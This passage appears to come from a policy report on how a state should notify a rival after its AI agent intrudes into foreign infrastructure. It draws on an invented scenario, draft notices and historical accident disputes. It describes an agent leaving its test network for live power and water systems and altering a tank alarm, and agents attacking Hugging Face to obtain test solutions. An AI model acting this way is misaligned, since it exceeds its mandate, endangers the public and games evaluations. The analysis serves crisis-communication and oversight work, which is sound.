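| Protective measures taken or planned | What the operator has shut down, and what the victim should change |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Whether anything the agent left behind could start again |

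The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was meant to let neighbouring countries protect people from radiation. Its list of what to report does not include who gave the orders. A radioactive cloud seldom looks like an attack, but an AI agent in a control network does, so the first notice also has to address whether the state intended the agent's action.

The convention also requires contact points that are available at all times, and the notifying state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information. For State A, that means having an official who can reach the unit at night and has permission to pass on what it tells her.

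### "We did not order this"

State A's ministers will want this sentence in the notice because it addresses State B's greatest fear. Leaving it out may look like an admission.

One successful message of this kind dates from 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on high alert and needed Moscow to know why. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent message line between the two governments. His message included the words "This is not directed at Russia", according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. It was easy to believe because television had shown everyone the reason for the alert, and the senders knew at first hand whom they had aimed it at. State A's defence minister has neither advantage at hour 6. He knows what he ordered, but he doesn't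 yet know what a colonel ordered or what a duty officer let pass.

In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the US government said it was a weather research aircraft. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that he had the pilot alive, the State Department replied that the authorities in Washington had not authorized the flight. Four days later, President Eisenhower took responsibility for it. After that, other governments would have had little reason to believe an American statement that some other flight was unauthorized.

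The American officials knew their story was false, whereas State A's minister may be sincere. State B can't tell the difference, and if State A withdraws its denial, State B will doubt the rest of the notice, including the parts that are true.

Alternatively, State A can write only that the intrusion came from one of its systems. Once it has matched the evidence to that system, State A is unlikely to have to withdraw the sentence, and State B can act on it. But the sentence reads like a confession with no explanation, and anyone in State B who already wants to retaliate will quote it.

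A narrower denial avoids most of this trouble. State A can check the statement "Neither our head of government nor our defence minister ordered this, and neither knew of it before 01:00 today" by talking to two people. State B may not believe it, but if it is true, nothing investigators find in the unit can disprove it. State A should add another level of command to the denial only after somebody has questioned the people at that level.

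### Private or public

Confidentiality was the default in the nuclear agreements. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, keeps all traffic between the centers confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) reproduces an annex in which the parties to the START arms treaty agreed not to publish the texts of one another's notifications. A private notice gives State B's ministers time to think and lets them accept an explanation without looking weak. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the durability of a U.S.–China incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

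A private notice can backfire when the state's public account contradicts it. Suppose State A admits the intrusion in its notice while its spokesman tells reporters that the armed forces respect foreign networks. State B can publish the notice, and State A will look dishonest to both State B and the public. Secrecy can also delay the warning, because the people who most need to know about the stolen password are engineers at a water utility, who don't receive diplomatic messages. Under the 1986 convention, the receiving state may use the information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence. State A could follow that model and request confidence only for the non-technical parts of its notice, so that State B can pass the technical details to any company that needs them.

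Making the first notice public makes sense when State B has already made a public accusation. Otherwise, it forces State B's leaders to respond the same day in front of their own audience, and it commits State A to a version of events before it knows what happened. Naming the water utility would also show criminals a possible target. If reporters are asking at hour 6, State A can reduce the risk of saying something that later proves false by saying only that it has told State B about an incident involving one of State A's systems and is giving State B the details directly.

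### Speaking for a company

If a company had run the agent, State A would have to decide who should write the notice. The 1986 convention makes the state responsible for notice even when the accident happens at a private facility under its jurisdiction. This rule is worth copying because a government can use an official channel and State B's ministers will expect an official answer.

But the government would be vouching for facts it can't check. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialists hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. If the company corrects its account a week later, the government has to correct its own, and State B may take this as a retraction even though the company had only searched its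 logs more thoroughly.

The government may not hear about the incident in time. According to VOA, Triolo thinks both Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American states have since begun to add their own. New York's deadline is about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A company that used all of that time would report to its own government a day after State A's hour-48 update.

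If the company speaks for itself, the victim gets the technical details sooner and from the people who have the transcripts. But a rival may think the company is speaking for the government, or that the government is staying silent to hide behind the company. State A could let the company warn the utility about the password at once, while State A sends State B's government a short notice that begins each second-hand fact with "the company tells us". If the company turns out to be wrong, State A has still reported accurately what it heard.

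### Agreed forms and corrections

The messages between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show how much two governments can draft in advance. Since 1988 the American center in the State Department and its counterpart in the Russian defence ministry have exchanged notices that their arms treaties require. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that operators test the line every two hours and that the forms are in effect authorized beforehand, so no senior official has to make a call each time. They add that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages without constant oversight from above. Any government, including China's, would struggle to send a notice at hour 6 if a leader had to approve every sentence.

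Under New START, a later nuclear arms treaty, the two sides used a numbered set of forms, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published. Every form has an identification number, references to earlier messages, the content, remarks, and an end line that repeats the number. Format 41 requests clarification, Format 42 clarifies, corrects or modifies an earlier notice, and Format 43 covers anything the other forms do not. Format 42 made a correction a routine message, whereas an improvised letter would have looked like backing down. A channel for agent incidents needs a correction form more than any other, because the first account will nearly always contain a mistake.

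The U.S. Air Force's *Administrative Tools* required staff to write "N/A" in any blank they did not fill. In a notice about an agent, the equivalent would be "not yet known", because State B can't tell whether an empty line means that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that somebody is hiding something. Under the 1987 agreement, each side writes in its own language and the receiver translates. State B will therefore read a phrase like "exceeded its instructions" in its translator's choice of words unless the two governments have agreed on an equivalent.

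### The notice at hour 6

In this invented example, State A sends the notice at 05:00 on Tuesday. The header gives a message number, the name and telephone number of an official who can reach the unit, and the time of the next message, which State A will send even if it has learned nothing more.

| State A's notice | Status |
|---|---|
| An AI agent on a test machine of our armed forces entered the networks of an electricity company and a water utility in your country. | Known |
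| At the water utility it reached the network that controls pumps and valves. | Known |
| We stopped the agent at 23:00 on Monday, nineteen hours after it entered the first network. | Known |
| It got into the water utility with a contractor's password, which we list in the annex and which you should cancel now. | Believed |
| It changed no settings at the water utility, but please have engineers check them by hand. | Believed |
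| Neither our head of government nor our defence minister ordered this, and neither knew of it before 01:00 today. | Known |
| We do not know whether anyone else directed the agent into these networks, or saw it there and let it continue. | Unknown |
| We do not know whether other copies of the agent hold the same passwords. | Unknown |

State A could have left out "of our armed forces" to sound less alarming, but State B may find a military address in its logs, and the omission would then look deliberate. Naming the water utility is riskier for State A, because it admits something that State B hasn't found. But it also lets the utility's engineers protect their pumps on Tuesday morning, and State B will notice that State A volunteered the information.

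The notice does not contain the claim, because at hour 6 State A hasn't yet recovered the mandate or questioned the officers.

### The update at hour 48

By 23:00 on Wednesday, State A has read more transcripts and recovered the written task. Its update has a new number and refers to the first notice.

| State A's update | Status |
|---|---|
| Correction: the agent did change a setting at the water utility. It raised the level at which the alarm on one storage tank sounds. | Known |
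| We found this forty minutes ago. A second copy of the agent made the change, and on Tuesday we had read only the first copy's transcript. | Known |
| The written task was to find weaknesses in a copy of monitoring software on our own test network. | Known |
| The task did not tell the agent to stay on that network, and the machine had a working internet connection. | Known |
| The agent left the test network because it treated live systems as better test subjects. | Believed |
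| The unit's duty officer received an automatic alert two hours after the agent entered the electricity company, and nobody stopped the agent for another seventeen hours. | Known |
| We do not know whether the officer understood the alert or chose to let the agent continue. | Unknown |
| Nobody has opened the files that the agent copied from the electricity company. | Believed |
| We have searched about half of the runs with the same set-up and found no other victims. We do not know about the rest. | Unknown |

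The correction comes first because an engineer may have to act on it, and the official should telephone it through without waiting for the rest of the update. State A loses some face over the alarm, but it had labelled the earlier sentence as a belief and asked State B to check, so it is revising an estimate. If the engineers did check on Tuesday, they may already have found the altered limit.

State A can now say that its agent did something the task did not call for. "Exceeded its instructions" would still mislead, because no instruction set the limit, and State A cannot say "without authorization" until it has the duty officer's account. Some of State A's officials will want to leave him out of the update. If State B learned about the alert from a leak a month later, it would conclude that State A had been protecting the officer.

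### A bad first notice

Tired officials under pressure would more naturally produce something like this, also invented:

> An AI agent recently exceeded its instructions and briefly accessed a commercial network in your country. State A did not order or approve this action. We have fully contained the incident, and no damage occurred. We regard the matter as closed.

Everyone who worked on this text may have believed it, but State A would have to withdraw nearly all of it within 48 hours. The agent had no written limit to exceed. "Briefly" refers to nineteen hours, and "a commercial network" refers to two companies and a set of pumps. The denial covers the whole state, including a duty officer whom nobody has questioned. "Fully contained" leaves out the second copy and any stored passwords, and "no damage" was a guess, because nobody had checked a tank alarm.

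State B can't act on the notice either. It lists no times to check against the logs and no password to cancel, and it ends with an instruction not to ask questions. A government that had ordered the intrusion would send much the same text.

### What the IAPS proposals would allow

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Karson and Koh's think tank, has published the most developed plans for a line that could carry such notices between Washington and Beijing. The channel the two governments have agreed on still had no public thresholds in mid-November.

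Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary and limited to communication, with no enforceable commitments. They prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like regulation. Their three tiers govern when and how the two sides use the line, and are based on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides that draws on the forum's ideas, defines information sharing as the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event, and incident response as the work of containing that event. State A's exchange with State B would start in the reporting tier and move within minutes to response, because State B has a password to cancel.

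The institute later widened the plan. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents together afterward. Their model is the talks that the American and Chinese militaries hold on safety at sea. The work on definitions and procedures would produce the forms described above, and State B could use the review to pursue the matter of the duty officer's seventeen hours.

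A voluntary channel is easy to set up and gives neither government much to bargain with. It also means State A could say nothing about the water utility without breaking a promise. The 1971 agreement, by contrast, imposed a duty to notify. No court would have enforced it during a nuclear crisis, but an official who wanted to send the notice could at least cite it when colleagues objected.

One risk of preferring civilian hosts is that a notice may not reach the military. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that the message never reached the defence ministry, whose radar crews saw an unidentified missile, and President Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert. Karson and Koh cite the American risk reduction center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer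 as deputy. In their AI version, the deputy would instead come from the government's AI testing body. If the agent came from a military unit, the center would then lack the person most likely to know whom to call. Godek and Elmgren's plan partly solves this problem by including both military and civilian cybersecurity officials.

The hour-6 notice also shows where Karson and Koh's ban on attribution and "clearly adversarial" incidents causes difficulty. Times, networks and passwords are technical, so the ban would allow them. The opening sentence attributes the intrusion to State A's own armed forces. A channel that barred such admissions could hardly carry a notice at all, so the ban presumably applies to accusations rather than admissions. The sentence about the head of government and the defence minister, which State B will read first, concerns orders, and those are not a technical matter.

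Read literally, the exclusion does not cover a disputed incident, because nobody can call it clearly adversarial while the two sides disagree, so the line can still be used. But if State B's ministers have concluded by Tuesday morning that this was an attack, they may not answer the notice.

There is evidence for a narrow approach. Soviet negotiators insisted on limiting the risk reduction centers to nuclear matters, and the 1987 agreement gave the centers no role in managing crises. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the line stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and its suspension of New START in 2023. It might well have closed if the two sides had filled it with accusations. Still, Armitage's message was about intentions, and he could send it because the agreement also let either side add messages of good will at its discretion.

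Karson and Koh's rule could keep accusations off the line while still letting a state describe its own orders. Any notice of an agent incident would open the line, and State B would concede nothing about what had happened by answering. State B would send its accusation through diplomats and quote the notice's number so that both governments could match the two files. The 1971 wording, "unexplained", would also be a better test than "adversarial" of which incidents qualify for the line. On Tuesday morning State A and State B disagree about whether the intrusion was an attack, but both can accept that it is unexplained.

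## How rivals received earlier claims of accident

State B's ministers have State A's notice and its update, but no quick way to tell whether to trust either. Other governments have been in that position, told by rivals or friends that a bomb or a missile was a mistake. Official records show when the explanation came, what supported it, and what the injured government asked for, received and believed. Four of these exchanges concerned an embassy, a frigate, a stray cruise missile and an airliner.

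### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The target was supposed to be the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, and official counts of the injured range from 20 to 27.

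On 8 May 1999, within a day of the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US defence secretary William Cohen and CIA director George Tenet gave the first American explanation. They called the bombing an error in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Cohen and Tenet, 1999). On 10 May Cohen blamed outdated maps and weak checks on targets, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), written for the US Congress's research service.

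China had already summoned the Security Council, where its representative described an attack with three missiles, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999). The Chinese government later counted five bombs, which shows that an injured state's first account can also be wrong.

On 10 May China's foreign minister demanded a public apology, a thorough investigation, a published report and severe punishment for those responsible. Chinese media did not report the American apologies until the next day, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until 14 May. China suspended its military, arms control and human rights talks with the United States. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in several Chinese cities.

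Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, brought the full explanation to Beijing on 16 June, forty days after the bombing. In *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), he described three failures. First, an intelligence officer who had the procurement agency's street address but not its coordinates tried to locate it by drawing lines across a map from three known buildings about a mile away. He wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on parallel streets, and marked a building some 300 metres from the right one. Second, the databases of places not to bomb still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Third, reviewers in Europe compared the target's coordinates with a database into which analysts had already entered the same coordinates, so the comparison could not reveal the error.

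Pickering also volunteered some damaging facts. The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade telephone book, some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory", and the map alone did not explain the bombing. One intelligence officer had suspected before the attack that the building was the wrong one, though not that it was an embassy. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), Tenet's testimony to a House committee in July, this officer telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he tried again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way.

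Pickering had to answer suspicions that Washington had ordered the attack or that a "rogue element" inside the government had arranged it. He argued that Washington had no motive, since it wanted China's help in the Security Council to end the war. As for a rogue element, he argued that the errors had arisen in "three separate and independent areas", some as early as 1997, when nobody could have planned for them.

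China rejected the whole explanation. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that the Chinese government and people could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. China gave its fullest reasons the following April, in the Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000). The ministry pointed out that the two buildings looked nothing alike and stood half a kilometre apart. It also found it hard to believe that several people had all neglected their duties and that every level of review had missed the mistake.

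That last objection is a good one, and Pickering had the answer but weakened it. It would be a suspicious coincidence for several reviewers to fail separately, but only one thing has to go wrong if they all rely on the same faulty database. Pickering did tell the Chinese that the databases were not independent of one another. But he also insisted that the errors were independent, to rule out a conspiracy, and this made the coincidence sound bigger than it was.

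China probably also grew more suspicious because, according to later reports that Dumbaugh cites, this was the only target the CIA had selected in the 78-day campaign. Tenet's testimony attributed the bombing partly to the agency's inexperience, since it had no written procedures for selecting targets. A reader in Beijing could as easily take the single target as a sign that the CIA had chosen the embassy deliberately.

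The two governments agreed on payments more easily than on the facts. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and it paid on 25 August. In December it agreed to ask Congress for $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American buildings in China, as the U.S. State Department's *State Legal Adviser on PRC Embassy Bombing Compensation* (1999) records. The Chinese payment depended on the American one. The governments signed without agreeing on what the $4.5 million was for. American officials called it a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it compensation in *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*.

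Relations between the United States and China recovered before the two governments had resolved their disputes over the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. On 11 September 1999 Clinton and Jiang met in Auckland and agreed to resume talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization. In the White House's *Press Briefing by NSC Advisor Sandy Berger, NEC Advisor Gene Sperling* (1999), Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, described the relationship as "back on track" and said that Jiang had mentioned the bombing in "quite a non-polemical way". The United States had not yet punished anyone or settled the claim for the embassy building. The two countries reached a trade agreement in November.

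In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and disciplined six others, according to the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000). China's foreign ministry said the Americans had told it that eight people had been punished, including the one dismissed. Within days China rejected this outcome and again demanded punishment for those responsible, although Dumbaugh notes that the December agreement had presumed China would make no more demands for explanation, apology or punishment. American officials replied that the matter was closed.

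### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to the US Navy article *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019).

Iraq promptly apologized and called the attack a case of mistaken identity. The Reagan administration had good reasons to accept this. It preferred Iraq to Iran in the war, and Reagan blamed Iran for the danger in the Gulf.

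Eight days after the attack, a team under Rear Admiral David Rogers arrived in Baghdad for a joint inquiry. On 29 May, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Rogers would not tell reporters whether the Iraqis had let his investigators question the pilot. A later Los Angeles Times (1987) report on the Pentagon's findings said that they had not, and that the pilot's superiors had spoken for him. The superiors described him as experienced, able to understand English, and tuned to the international radio channel.

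The Stark had radioed two warnings, but the Iraqis told Rogers that the pilot had heard neither, thought he had fired at an Iranian ship, and learned the truth from the news the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*. An American investigator could have tested this story by questioning the pilot for an hour. Without access to him, the Americans had only the word of officers who had good reason to protect their air force.

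The two governments also disagreed about where the ship had been. Iraq said it was inside the zone where Iraq had warned it would attack shipping. The Pentagon denied this, citing the positions recorded by other craft. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the Stark well outside the war zones that Iraq and Iran had declared. Both governments still called the attack an accident, and they agreed on procedures to prevent another one. The Pentagon kept the procedures secret because they were "very sensitive".

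In 1989 Iraq agreed to pay about $27 million to the families of the dead. In 2011, after the fall of Saddam Hussein, a $400 million settlement also covered the wounded and other American claims against his government.

### A BrahMos missile in Pakistan, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile crossed into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu in Punjab. It carried no live warhead and hurt nobody, but it damaged some property. Pakistan's military had tracked the missile and announced the intrusion the next day.

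India's defence ministry issued its explanation on 11 March. In a few sentences, it attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a court of enquiry. It did not name the type of missile, describe the malfunction or offer any data.

Pakistan's foreign ministry replied on 12 March by asking what kind of missile this was, what path it had been meant to follow, why it had not destroyed itself in flight, and whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance. It also asked why India had not told Pakistan at once, and whether the armed forces had been handling the missile or "some rogue elements". The ministry said an internal inquiry would not be enough because the missile had landed in Pakistan, and it demanded a joint one. Prime Minister Imran Khan said that Pakistan could have responded in kind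 but had shown restraint.

India never agreed to a joint inquiry. On 23 August its air force announced that three officers had not followed standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. The next day Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected this as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

A more specific account of the cause came out in 2024, and only because one of the dismissed officers had sued. According to Indian press reports, the air force told the Delhi High Court that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box. Giving this explanation in March 2022 would have answered some of Pakistan's questions, but it would also have revealed something about how India stores its missiles.

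### Flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died, most of them Iranians and Canadians.

For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. On 9 January Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence from several sources indicated an Iranian missile. The head of Iran's civil aviation authority answered that this was impossible. On 11 January Iran's armed forces admitted that they had shot the aircraft down through human error, mistaking it for a hostile target. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force then said that he had informed his superiors on the day of the crash. Some of the officials who denied the missile may therefore have been sincere, even though others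 in the government already knew the truth.

Ukraine, Canada and the other countries that had lost citizens demanded a full and transparent investigation, punishment for those responsible, and compensation. Iran kept the flight recorders for six months before French investigators read them. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed a missile unit that had misaligned its radar and fired without permission. Ukraine's foreign minister called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes.

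Iran offered $150,000 for each victim, a sum it set without negotiating. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison. That July, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

The outside governments partly believed the final version. In June 2021 a Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it did not accept that one unit's mistake explained the disaster. It blamed senior Iranian officials for keeping the airspace open despite the danger that night. The secretary of Ukraine's security council said publicly that he thought the attack was deliberate.

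### The answers side by side

| | Belgrade, 1999 | USS Stark, 1987 | BrahMos, 2022 | Flight PS752, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | Next day; full account after 40 days | Prompt apology | After two days | After three days of denial |
| Evidence offered | Detailed report with maps and photographs | The pilot's superiors' account of what he saw and heard | A short statement without data | Technical reports; flight recorders read after six months |
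| What the other side sought | Apology, investigation, published report, punishment, later payment | Facts about the attack, safeguards, payment | Joint inquiry and answers to technical questions | Transparent investigation, punishment, negotiated compensation |
| What it got | Apologies, a report, promises of $32.5 million, seven or eight people disciplined | Apology, joint inquiry without the pilot, secret safeguards, about $27 million | Regret and three dismissals | Admission, late access to the recorders, an offer of $150,000 per victim, ten convictions |
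| Did it believe the explanation? | No, in public | Yes, that it was an accident | Found it inadequate | Canada's experts ruled out premeditation but not wider fault |
| How it ended | Talks resumed after four months; China still disputed the facts | No breach in relations | No retaliation; no joint inquiry | No agreed settlement; a case in the world court |

### Ending a crisis without being believed

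China never publicly accepted that the bombing of its Belgrade embassy was a mistake, and Pakistan never accepted India's account as sufficient. Neither retaliated with force, and China was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States within four months. So a government can fail to persuade its rival that an incident was an accident and still get through the crisis.

The documents show only public positions. Jiang may have privately decided during the summer of 1999 that the Americans had blundered, and found it useful to keep the accusation open. Or he may have still thought they did it on purpose, but decided that the trade deal mattered more. Either would fit what he did in Auckland, and either would be good enough for a state that claims an accident mainly to avoid being attacked.

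It is harder to say what allowed the recovery. The United States apologized at the highest level, quickly paid compensation for the victims, and had something China wanted. Pakistan had suffered no deaths, which made restraint much easier. The downing of PS752 killed the most people and has led to the longest dispute. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a payment from that of a shared interest or a low death toll.

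This gives State A's ministers some grounds to care less about winning the argument over their agent and more about giving State B's leaders reasons to move on. But leaving the argument unresolved has a drawback. The United States paid for the embassy and considered the matter closed, but China was still demanding punishment eleven months after the bombing. If State A has a second incident, State B will judge the new claim with the old one in mind.

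### What delay and thin evidence cost

Iran's three days of denial did it the most harm. Canada had announced the missile before Iran admitted it, so Iran got little credit for the admission, and readers expected its later reports to conceal something. India's two days of silence were less damaging because it had not denied anything. Still, one of Pakistan's first questions was about the silence, and India had allowed Pakistan to tell the story first.

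The Belgrade case also shows the danger of explaining too soon. The American government blamed an old map within a day, before it understood what had happened, and five weeks later Pickering had to explain that the map was only part of the cause. A Chinese official who suspected a cover story could point to the change. The government would have done better to say on 8 May that the bombing was an error and that the cause was not yet known.

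However, more evidence did not always make a claim more likely to be believed. Pickering's account was the most detailed of the four, but China rejected it outright. The United States accepted Iraq's account, which was among the thinnest and lacked its main witness. The responses depended mostly on what each government already thought of the other. Washington regarded Iraq as a useful partner against Iran. Chinese newspapers had been condemning the Kosovo war for weeks before the bombing, and many Chinese readers took the attack as punishment for that criticism.

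State A should therefore not expect its transcripts to persuade a cabinet that already thinks the worst. They might persuade the technical staff who brief the cabinet, which would help because the cabinet will ask those staff whether an accident is possible. Missing evidence does damage whatever the relationship between the two states, because sceptics in the other government can keep asking about each specific gap. Pakistan was still asking for a joint inquiry more than five months after the launch.

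### Punishment in place of access

India refused a joint inquiry and dismissed three officers. Iran resisted outside scrutiny and tried ten of its own people in its own court. In both cases the other side had asked to see for itself how the event happened, but was instead told of punishments it could not check. Dismissals appeal to governments because they show that the government takes the matter seriously without revealing anything about its weapons.

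The American case is less clear, since China had itself demanded punishment. But China wanted the "perpetrators" of an attack brought to justice, while the CIA disciplined people for careless work, with penalties ranging from a warning to dismissal. Those penalties may seem about right if the bombing was an accident. To anyone who thought it was deliberate, a letter of reprimand for destroying an embassy was absurdly mild, and looked like further proof that the officers had carried out someone's wishes.

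Punishing individuals can also contradict the state's explanation. Pickering had told the Chinese that no single organization or person was to blame. After the penalties, a lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called the group scapegoats and said it was unjust to blame individuals for a fault in the system. He was defending a client, but his argument was close to the one the US government had made in Beijing.

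Iraq is an exception. Neither government announced any punishment of the pilot, but the Stark's captain and weapons officer received reprimands for failing to defend the ship and left the US Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The United States did not get the pilot, but it got a joint inquiry and agreed procedures, which were more useful to the next American ship than a court-martial in Baghdad would have been.

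### How far the cases carry over to an AI agent

These four cases are well known partly because the explanations came out, drew a public response and did not lead to war. A claim of accident that failed and was followed by fighting might teach something different, and a deliberate act that passed for an accident would not be on any such list. The United States and Iraq were not adversaries in 1987, and Ukraine had ordinary relations with Iran before the airliner was shot down, so only Belgrade and the BrahMos launch involve two governments with long-standing reasons to suspect each other. All four incidents also caused visible physical damage, whereas State B has lost some files and the use of a server for forty minutes, and cannot be sure what else the intruder did.

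None of the cases involved software that somebody could copy or run again, so the AI agent changes what the two governments can ask for. There is no pilot to interview or put on trial. State A can retire the model, but that punishes nobody, and deleting it would destroy something that State B might reasonably want examined. The officers who set the task can still be questioned and disciplined, as can the duty officer who received an alert and let seventeen hours pass. State A will be tempted to offer the duty officer's dismissal as its answer, but the Indian precedent suggests that State B would keep asking for the record.

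Investigators may also have a full record of what the agent did. Rogers had to take the word of the pilot's superiors about what the pilot heard on the radio. If State A's unit kept its transcripts, they would show each command the agent gave and each reply it received, including any sign that it had entered a working electricity company's network. Investigators could search for the point at which it left the test network and read what it wrote about that. The agent's written reasoning might not accurately explain why it acted, but it would be much more than the Americans got in Baghdad.

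State A could also rerun the agent, giving the same model the same task on a sealed copy of the network a hundred times and counting how often it tries to leave. Iraq had no such test for its claim that a pilot over the Gulf mistook a frigate for an Iranian ship. The results would need careful interpretation because the agent's behaviour would vary between runs and State A would choose the conditions. A high count would make the accident more believable, but it would also show that State A had been running a dangerous agent on a machine with an internet connection. A count of zero would weaken State A's claim, although a small change in the set-up might explain the result.

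The record makes it harder to refuse access gracefully. Iraq could keep the pilot out of a meeting, and the American admiral could decline to discuss his absence with reporters. If State A admits that a transcript exists, State B knows exactly what State A is withholding. Yet State A has more to lose by handing over the transcript than Iraq had by producing the pilot, because a complete transcript would show State B the tools State A's military uses and the weaknesses it knows how to exploit.

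## Checking whether the claim is true

In the invented case, State A has questioned the duty officer by the following Tuesday. He says he took the automatic alert for a fault in the monitoring tool and ignored it. State A now claims outright that its agent left the test network without authorization, and it hands over the transcripts of both copies of the agent. State B's ministers ask their technical staff how likely the claim is to be true.

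The staff can't prove the claim either way, but they can ask how much more often they would expect to see each piece of evidence after an accident than after an ordered operation. If State A could produce a document just as easily in both cases, the document doesn't help them judge the claim, however long it is.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How someone could fake or select it |
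|---|---|---|---|
| Traces on the victim's machines | What the intruder did, when and how fast | State B | An intruder can plant decoys and work through bystanders' machines |
| Timing of the notice | Whether State A came forward before it had to | State B knows when it arrived; only State A knows when it could have sent it | Easy to stage if State A planned the intrusion |
| Choice of targets | Whether the task explains where the agent went | State B, for its own networks | An operator can write a task that leads to the target |
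| Transcripts | The task, the commands and the agent's written reasoning | State A | Hard to forge where State B has traces to compare; easy to leave some out |
| Mandate and approval records | What the operator allowed, and who signed for it | State A | Easy to write afterwards, or to keep the real order in another file |
| Tamper-evident logs | That a record has not changed since a certain time | State A, with a short code held elsewhere | Hard to alter, but useless for anything that never went into the log |
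| A rerun of the model | How often the model strays under given conditions | Whoever has the model, normally State A | Easy to bias through the set-up |

### What State B can see for itself

State B's own traces are the best place to start, because State A can't choose which of them State B sees. When Hugging Face was attacked, its log held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The company used AI agents to analyze the log and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. State B should have such a model ready before it needs one. It would also be unlikely to want to send the record of an intrusion into its power companies to a foreign AI provider.

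The log contained much more information about the attack than about the attacker. Even if Hugging Face had been able to identify the model, that would not have settled who was behind the attack, because companies and governments now use the same models. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, Anthropic was reportedly helping the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, use its Mythos model in offensive operations.

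Motive was even harder to establish. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covered about 17,600 actions, from which the company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had the agents' transcripts and concluded that most of the attackers mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Many agents wanted both, but Hugging Face, a skilled victim with a very full log, still got the emphasis wrong. The intentions of the people behind the agents are a step further removed from such a log.

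An early notice is evidence that State A did not order the intrusion, unless it had the notice drafted before the agent started, because a government that had ordered one would usually wait to see whether anyone noticed. A late notice is weaker evidence that the state did order it, because accidents can also be reported late. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about an intrusion that nobody suspects it of ordering.

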